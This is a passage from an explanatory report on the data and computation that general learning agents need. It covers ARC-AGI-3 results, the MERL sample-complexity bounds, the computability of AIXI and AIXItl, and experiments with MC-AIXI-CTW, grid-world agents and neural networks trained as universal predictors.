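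However, positions in the games do recur, even though there are 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible images, so the games don't test whether a system can manage without recurring states. The foundation's own software draws each level as a graph and merges move sequences that lead to the same position. Players can also undo a move or restart a level, so mistakes are rarely permanent. With enough steps, methods that depend on revisiting can make some progress. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the runner-up in a 2025 preview, with 6.71%, built a graph of the images it had seen. The winner, with 12.58%, trained a network to predict which actions would change the image. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that the preview allowed up to 96,000 steps per game.

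We also can't tell from the scores where a model's sense of similarity comes from. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and may have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

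## What general learning costs in data and computation

A similarity relation reduces the experience an agent needs only in environments that fit the relation. Without one, an agent can still choose among hypotheses about the whole environment, but it may need a great deal of experience to find the right hypothesis and a great deal of computation to act on it.

### How MERL tests its models

*The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) proves a finite bound on the experience an agent needs when its environment may depend on the whole history. The paper's algorithm, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), receives a list of N models, one of which is the true environment, along with a margin ε and a permitted failure probability δ.

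Algorithms for finite MDPs reject a model when its transition probabilities are too far from the observed frequencies. MERL has no such frequencies, because it never visits a history twice. It compares predicted and actual rewards instead:

1. Take the best policy for each model still on the list, and calculate how much discounted reward every model predicts for it over the next d steps. Find the policy and the two models whose predictions are furthest apart.
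2. If they differ by more than ε/4, follow that policy for d steps and record the discounted reward R that it brings.
3. Charge the higher prediction with the amount by which it exceeded R, and the lower one with the amount by which it fell short of R. Multiply both amounts by 1 − γ, so that neither is larger than 1.
4. Reject a model if its charges over E such tests add up to at least √(2E · log(E/δ₁)), where δ₁ is a small fraction of δ.
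5. If no two predictions differ by more than ε/4, take one step of the best policy for the first model on the list. Then start again.

The number of steps d is log(8/((1 − γ)ε))/(1 − γ). This is an effective horizon, and rewards beyond it change the value by less than ε/8. MERL also keeps separate totals for large and small disagreements, and it checks the condition in step 4 only at certain values of E.

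MERL combines tests that begin from different histories, whereas a frequency combines repeated visits to one state. MERL can do this because the true model's average charge is zero whatever the history. The true model's total therefore changes only by chance and is unlikely ever to reach the threshold. While the true model is on the list, its prediction lies between the highest and lowest predictions, so at least one of those two is off by more than ε/8 on average. These errors add up in proportion to the number of tests, but the threshold grows only slightly faster than the square root of that number.

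When the remaining models agree to within ε/4 on the value of every policy that is best for one of them, the best policy for the first model falls short of the optimum by at most 5ε/8, whichever of them is true.

Suppose MERL has to choose between the two rules of the light maze, with γ = 0.9, 95% confidence and a margin of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Each test lasts 51 steps, or about ten trials. The two rules' predicted returns differ by 1.6 on average, so the false rule's total rises by about 0.16 per test. It reaches the threshold after roughly 1,300 tests, or about 13,000 trials. A Bayesian agent with the same two rules was 99.86% sure after three favourable trials. MERL is slower because it uses only the total return of each test, and because its threshold has to work for any kind of return, however noisy.

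With probability at least 1 − δ, and apart from constants and smaller logarithms, the number of steps at which MERL is more than ε below the optimum is at most

N / (ε² (1 − γ)³) · log²(N / (δε(1 − γ))).

This bound resembles the one for tabular learners, with the number of models in place of the number of state-action pairs. Like the tabular bound, it holds even if the agent can't undo its mistakes, and it doesn't require states to recur. The constants are so large that the full formula allows about ten trillion bad steps for the two rules of the maze.

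Lattimore and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better for every class of N models. Their example resembles the one behind the lower bound for tabular learners. It has four states and N actions, one of which has slightly better odds of reward than the others, and each of the N models makes a different action the better one. Any algorithm needs on the order of

N / (ε² (1 − γ)³) · log(1/δ)

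steps, so MERL's bound is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. The states in this example recur constantly. The cost comes from having to try N actions that look alike.

### Why acting can cost N when predicting costs ln N

A mixture's total prediction error is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. With equal weights on N models, this bound is ln N, or about 13.8 for a million models. Under the bounds for MERL, acting well can take a number of steps proportional to N rather than ln N.

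Imagine a corridor with a million doors. One of them gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent opens it, and the others never give anything. The agent has one model for each door and weights the models equally. On average it opens about half a million doors before it finds the right one.

Its predictions are very accurate throughout. Before the first attempt it gives "no reward" a probability of 0.999999, and it nearly always gets no reward. If it always guesses the more likely percept, it makes at most one mistake, apart from a possible tie between the last two doors. The mixture assigns a probability of exactly one in a million to the whole sequence of percepts up to and including the first reward, because only one of the million models fits it. The total logarithmic loss is therefore 13.8, however long the search takes.

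Every percept tests all the models here too, but nearly all of them predict the same percept. Finding nothing behind a closed door rules out one model and leaves the relative probabilities of the other 999,999 unchanged. An agent can therefore predict the results of its actions almost perfectly and still know almost nothing about which action is best.

The amount of data an agent needs depends on whether some action leads the models to make different predictions. The agent that compared the current light with one up to a hundred trials earlier had 200 rules but needed only about 27 trials, because about half of the rules failed each test. Similarly, if a sign showed the agent after each attempt whether the right door had a higher or lower number, it could find the door in at most 20 attempts. MERL's bound is the same in both cases because it depends on the number of models, not on how easily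 an experiment can separate them.

### Infinite classes and hidden states

MERL also works with some infinite classes of models. The distance between two models is the largest difference in value that any policy can have between them after any history. If finitely many balls of radius ε cover the class, a modified MERL treats each ball as a single model. N is then the number of balls, and the guarantee holds for a margin of 2ε. Lattimore and colleagues state this result for compact classes, which have a finite cover for every ε.

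This version does far worse than a table in small MDPs. Suppose the agent in the light maze knows everything except the four payoff probabilities. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.2 in each payoff changes any value by less than 0.5. For a radius of 0.5, three values for each payoff are enough, which makes 3⁴ = 81 balls. If the payoffs might also depend on the ten previous lights, there are 4,096 payoff probabilities, and the same grid has 3⁴⁰⁹⁶ balls, a number with 1,955 digits. A tabular learner's bound grows only in proportion to the number of entries, which is 4,096 here.

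The table is better because each sample of a payoff counts against every model that is wrong about that payoff, whatever the model implies about other payoffs. MERL counts a sample only against the two models, or balls, in the current test. Lattimore and colleagues point out the same exponential growth for MDPs with S states, where the true dependence on S is at most quadratic. They leave open whether some version of MERL could match the specialised algorithms.

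No finite bound on the number of steps needed to learn holds for every computable environment. In a guessing task, for example, the agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next bit of a sequence. For every n, some computable sequences begin with n arbitrary bits, because a program can simply list them. Averaged over all possible lists, any agent guesses half of the n bits correctly, so for some lists it stays far below the optimum for much of that time. Since n can be any number, no fixed number of steps is enough for the whole class. A bound can still exist if it depends on the true environment, as ln(1/w) does.

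Hidden states can greatly increase the experience an agent needs to learn even a finite environment. Lattimore and colleagues cite 2005 work by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour that gives exponential bounds for learning in finite POMDPs and shows that these are essentially impossible to improve. For example, suppose an agent opens a combination lock by pressing one of two buttons 20 times, and gets a reward only if the whole sequence is right. Every percept before the reward looks the same. About 40 hidden states describe the lock, since they only need to record the position in the sequence and whether the agent has already made a mistake. There are 2²⁰ sequences, so the agent needs about half a million attempts on average, or ten million steps. If it could see the hidden state, each failed attempt would reveal one correct press, and it would open the lock after at most 20 failures.

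Each extra digit adds one bit to the shortest description of the lock, raises the bound on the prediction error by ln 2 (about 0.69), and doubles the number of sequences the agent may have to try. This holds as long as the reward stays within the agent's effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, a reward 20 steps away still counts for 82% of an immediate one.

Lattimore and colleagues also criticise sample complexity, the measure they use. In some unrealistic classes, an algorithm could minimise it by going straight into a trap, where it would receive no reward but would never again fall below the best available value. MERL doesn't do this, so its bound is worse in such classes. They consider this a flaw in the measure, since entering a trap is bad by any realistic standard.

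### Planning without stored values

An agent that has learned its environment still has to choose its actions. The direct method considers every sequence of actions and percepts up to a horizon of m steps. With A actions and E percepts, the time this takes grows as (A · E)ᵐ. The light maze has two actions and six percepts, so looking six steps ahead involves about three million sequences. The effective horizon for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 is 44 steps, and looking that far ahead involves about 3 × 10⁴⁷ sequences.

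If the agent knows that the maze has ten Markov states, it can do the same calculation with 44 passes over a table of 20 values. Neither a universal agent nor MERL can reuse stored values this way. Even with instant access to each percept's probability, calculating the values of optimal policies would take time exponential in the horizon.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares this with known results on planning. An algorithm can find an optimal policy for an MDP in polynomial time, but the general planning problem for POMDPs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

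### How far AIXI is from computable

No algorithm can compute AIXI, even with unlimited time, because its mixture includes every program and no algorithm can determine in general which programs will keep producing output. Leike and Hutter measure its degree of incomputability with the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by the help a computer would need to solve them.

The first level contains problems that a program can solve by calculating the answer and stopping. The second adds the other limit-computable problems, for which a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the answer. The third allows the same guessing by a program that can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program stops. The fourth requires a stronger oracle that can also determine whether programs using the first oracle stop.

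For agents with an endless life and discounted rewards, the results are as follows.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its computable environment | Level 1 or 2 | Level 1 |
| AIXI with a recursive definition of value | Level 2 or 3 | Level 2 |
| AIXI with Hutter's original definition of value | Level 3 or 4 | Level 3 |

The lower limits for AIXI hold for a particular choice of universal computer.

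Ties between actions are one source of difficulty. A program that estimates the values of two actions more and more accurately will eventually identify the better one if the values differ. If they are equal, it may keep switching between them, and no finite calculation will prove that the choice doesn't matter. An agent that accepts a loss of ε can keep its current choice until another action looks better by a set margin, so it stops switching once the estimates have settled.

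The other source is the definition of value. Some programs in the mixture eventually stop printing percepts. Hutter's original formula takes the limit of ever longer futures, on the condition that the percepts never stop, which no finite amount of observation can confirm. The recursive formula adds the immediate reward to the value one step later, without this condition.

With both changes, Leike and Hutter obtain a limit-computable agent that has an infinite lifetime and comes within ε of the highest expected reward under AIXI's mixture. A program for this agent can run for any length of time and then give its current best guess, but it can't compute how good that guess is.

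Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be limit computable to be of any use in practical research. The original AIXI is not limit computable, but it had already inspired a working program before they made this argument. That program plans a fixed number of steps ahead. If the agent's lifetime is finite, the original AIXI also has a limit-computable version that is within ε of optimal.

### The price of AIXItl

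Hutter proposed a computable agent, AIXItl, in 2000. It considers all programs of at most l bits that need at most t units of time to choose an action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will achieve. Some of these estimates would be too high, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a chosen length for proofs that a program never overestimates its reward. At every step, it then runs the programs with such a proof and takes the action with the highest estimate.

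By this measure, AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. Searching through proofs of up to P bits takes time proportional to P² · 2ᴾ, and each later step takes time proportional to 2ˡ · t. Hutter would have preferred an agent that matches every program with time limit t while needing only time t itself, but he considers 2ˡ · t the realistic aim.

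The multiple doesn't grow as the history gets longer, but it is extremely large for any interesting program. With l = 100 bits, enough for about 12 characters of text, there are more than 10³⁰ programs. If each took a millionth of a second to run, the agent would need about 40 quadrillion years to choose a single action.

Faster computers would let AIXItl consider only slightly longer programs. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, more hardware and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold each year. If AIXItl could use all of this growth, its program length limit l could rise by 3.3 bits a year, or about four characters over ten years.

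### A working approximation

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) introduced MC-AIXI-CTW, the first practical agent based directly on AIXI. The agent replaces the class of all programs with a much smaller class of models, and the full search through possible futures with random simulation. Kim and Lee later compared it with their own agent.

The models are prediction suffix trees, which predict one bit at a time from the most recent bits of the history. One small tree has three leaves, each giving the probability that the next bit is 1. The probability is 0.1 if the last bit was 1, 0.3 if the last two bits were 1 and then 0, and 0.5 otherwise. The prior favours small trees, and with a maximum depth of three bits, it gives this tree's structure a weight of 1/32.

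The number of trees grows roughly as 2 to the power of 2ᴰ, where D is the maximum depth, so an agent couldn't update them one by one. Context tree weighting gives exactly the same mixture in a time proportional to D. For every recent context up to length D, the algorithm counts how many zeros and ones have followed. After a zeros and b ones, its estimate for another one is

(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1),

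which is about 0.86 after nine ones and one zero. The algorithm also keeps, for each context, the probability of all the bits that have followed it. This is an equal average of two numbers. One comes from the context's own counts. The other is the product of the corresponding probabilities for the two contexts that are one bit longer. Working from the longest context to the shortest then gives the mixture over all trees.

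The method is no longer universal and relies on repetition again. Each leaf of its tree learns by counting what has followed a particular recent context, which can recur even though a whole history doesn't. If a tree of limited depth describes the true environment, the bound on the total prediction error grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and each leaf adds to the bound. If no such tree predicts well, the agent will perform poorly. In the maze where the light from a hundred trials earlier matters, the tree would have to reach back about 2,000 bits, and almost no context that long would occur twice.

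To plan, the agent runs simulated futures that start from its present history and last a fixed number of steps. The mixture supplies the percepts. After a simulated history h, the agent chooses the action a with the highest

(estimated value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1) + C · √(log T(h) / T(h, a)),

where T(h) is the number of simulations that have passed through h, T(h, a) is the number that then took a, and C is a constant that controls exploration. It tries each untested action first. Once a simulation goes beyond the histories it has stored, it continues with random actions. The agent then updates the average return for every stored history along the path.

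Inside the simulation, the agent can return to the same imagined history thousands of times, try different actions there and average the results, because it can always restart from the present. This lets Veness and colleagues adapt a convergence proof for finite MDPs by treating each history as a state. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the values that a full search of the same model would give.

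The agent was tested on eight small tasks. This table lists what it needed for near-optimal play and the average reward per step it then achieved.

| Task | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Search time per action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
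| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

Rewards have a different scale in each task, so scores can't be compared across tasks. In the tiger task, the agent faces two doors, one with gold behind it and the other with a tiger. The reward is 10 for finding the gold, −100 for finding the tiger, and −1 for listening, which locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. In the extended version, the agent starts on a chair. It has to listen while sitting and stand up before it can open a door, and the reward for the gold is 30.

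Different tasks needed the most data and the most computation. Poker needed by far the most experience, although it has only three cards and the agent looked just two steps ahead. Even the best strategy wins an average of only 1/18 of a chip per round against this opponent, which is hard to detect among much larger random wins and losses. The tiger tasks needed the most computation. When Veness and colleagues replaced the search with a simpler one that compares only first actions and then plays at random, the score in the extended tiger task fell from 3.97 to −0.97. Scores in most of the other tasks hardly changed, which suggests that learning a good model was the harder part there.

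MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two other learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task where they could be compared. A larger test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ underlying states, in which the agent saw only nearby walls, food and ghosts in its line of sight, and a few other signals. Over 250,000 steps it learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

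The agent also needed help with exploration. In theory, a Bayesian agent explores whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring, but it counts only rewards within its planning horizon. The horizons here were between 2 and 12 steps, so Veness and colleagues made the agent take random actions at a rate that declined over time. They thought it unrealistic to expect this version to handle real images or sound.

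### Short horizons in grid worlds

Aslanides and colleagues encountered the same limits in 2017, when they compared several universal agents in grid worlds. The agent sees only which of the four neighbouring cells are walls. Each move gives a reward of −1, and walking into a wall gives −10. In the standard test, one hidden cell in a 10 × 10 grid gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at every step the agent spends there.

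Even this class of environments was too large to list in memory, since a 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of cell has 2³⁶ versions, or about 70 billion. Aslanides and colleagues avoided this in two ways. In one version, the agent knows the whole layout except for the position of the rewarding cell, which leaves 100 models for a 10 × 10 grid. In the other, the agent considers a far larger class of grids but keeps separate beliefs about each cell instead of a list of models, so an update takes the same time however large the grid is.

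The Bayesian agent did much better with separate beliefs about each cell, although it knew less at the start. It had more to learn, so it explored more and was less likely to get stuck. But in a 20 × 20 grid with several rewarding cells, it settled on an inferior cell after exploring much of the maze and never found the best one.

Planning was the main difficulty. The agents used 600 simulations per action and looked only six steps ahead, although their discount of γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 459 steps at a tolerance of 1%. The worst-case time to choose one action is proportional to the product of the numbers of simulations, steps, models and actions, which here is 600 · 6 · 100 · 5, or 1.8 million. Much of this computation is wasted because an agent that walks left and then right is back in the same cell with a longer history, which the planner treats as a new situation. Aslanides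 and colleagues say that the search can't avoid considering many such circular plans.

With short horizons, the Bayesian agent usually earned more reward than Thompson sampling, even though Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal and the Bayesian agent isn't. As in the later tests of Inq, Thompson sampling often picked a model whose reward was too far away for its planner to find. It also spent whole planning periods waiting at empty cells. Thompson sampling needs less computation because it plans with one model at a time, and the difference in reward shrank when both agents had a tenth of a second per action and looked ten steps ahead.

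In a grid where the rewarding cell always gave a reward, an agent that acted on the simplest model not yet ruled out beat the Bayesian agent with equal prior weights. "Simplest" meant first in a list that began with the cells near the starting position, so this agent searched nearby cells first. It did better because this order happened to suit a short-sighted searcher.

### Neural networks as universal predictors

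A neural network can approximate a mixture without calculating the mixture's weights. To train it, one repeatedly picks a source at random, generates a sequence from it and trains the network to predict each symbol from the ones before. The predictor with the lowest average logarithmic loss is the mixture of all the sources, weighted by how often each one is picked. A network that trains well enough therefore comes close to Bayesian prediction on such data. Training takes a lot of computation, but each prediction afterwards takes little.

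Grau-Moya and colleagues applied this idea to Solomonoff's prior in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They ran random programs on a universal computer and trained several kinds of network on the output, including transformers, the design behind current language models. Their results suggest that networks can learn general prediction strategies from such data. Training covers only programs that are short and fast enough to run, so the guarantee for every computable source doesn't extend to the trained networks.

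Language models learn from text instead, but they can predict other kinds of data too. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because likely symbols can have short codes. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, to compress pieces of images to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. The image format PNG reached 58.5% on the same images, and the audio format FLAC reached 30.3% on the speech. The Chinchilla figures leave out the size of the model, which a strict measure of description length would include.

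By 2026, systems built on such networks could do far more than predict. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Training accounts for most of the data and computation this generality requires. According to the same report, the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year over the last decade, or about a millionfold in total.

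Training of this kind can greatly reduce the experience a system needs in a new environment, because it gives more weight to hypotheses that are likely to be true. In the combination lock, a system that has learned which sequences people tend to choose could try those first. If the sequence is random, the system still needs about half a million attempts on average.
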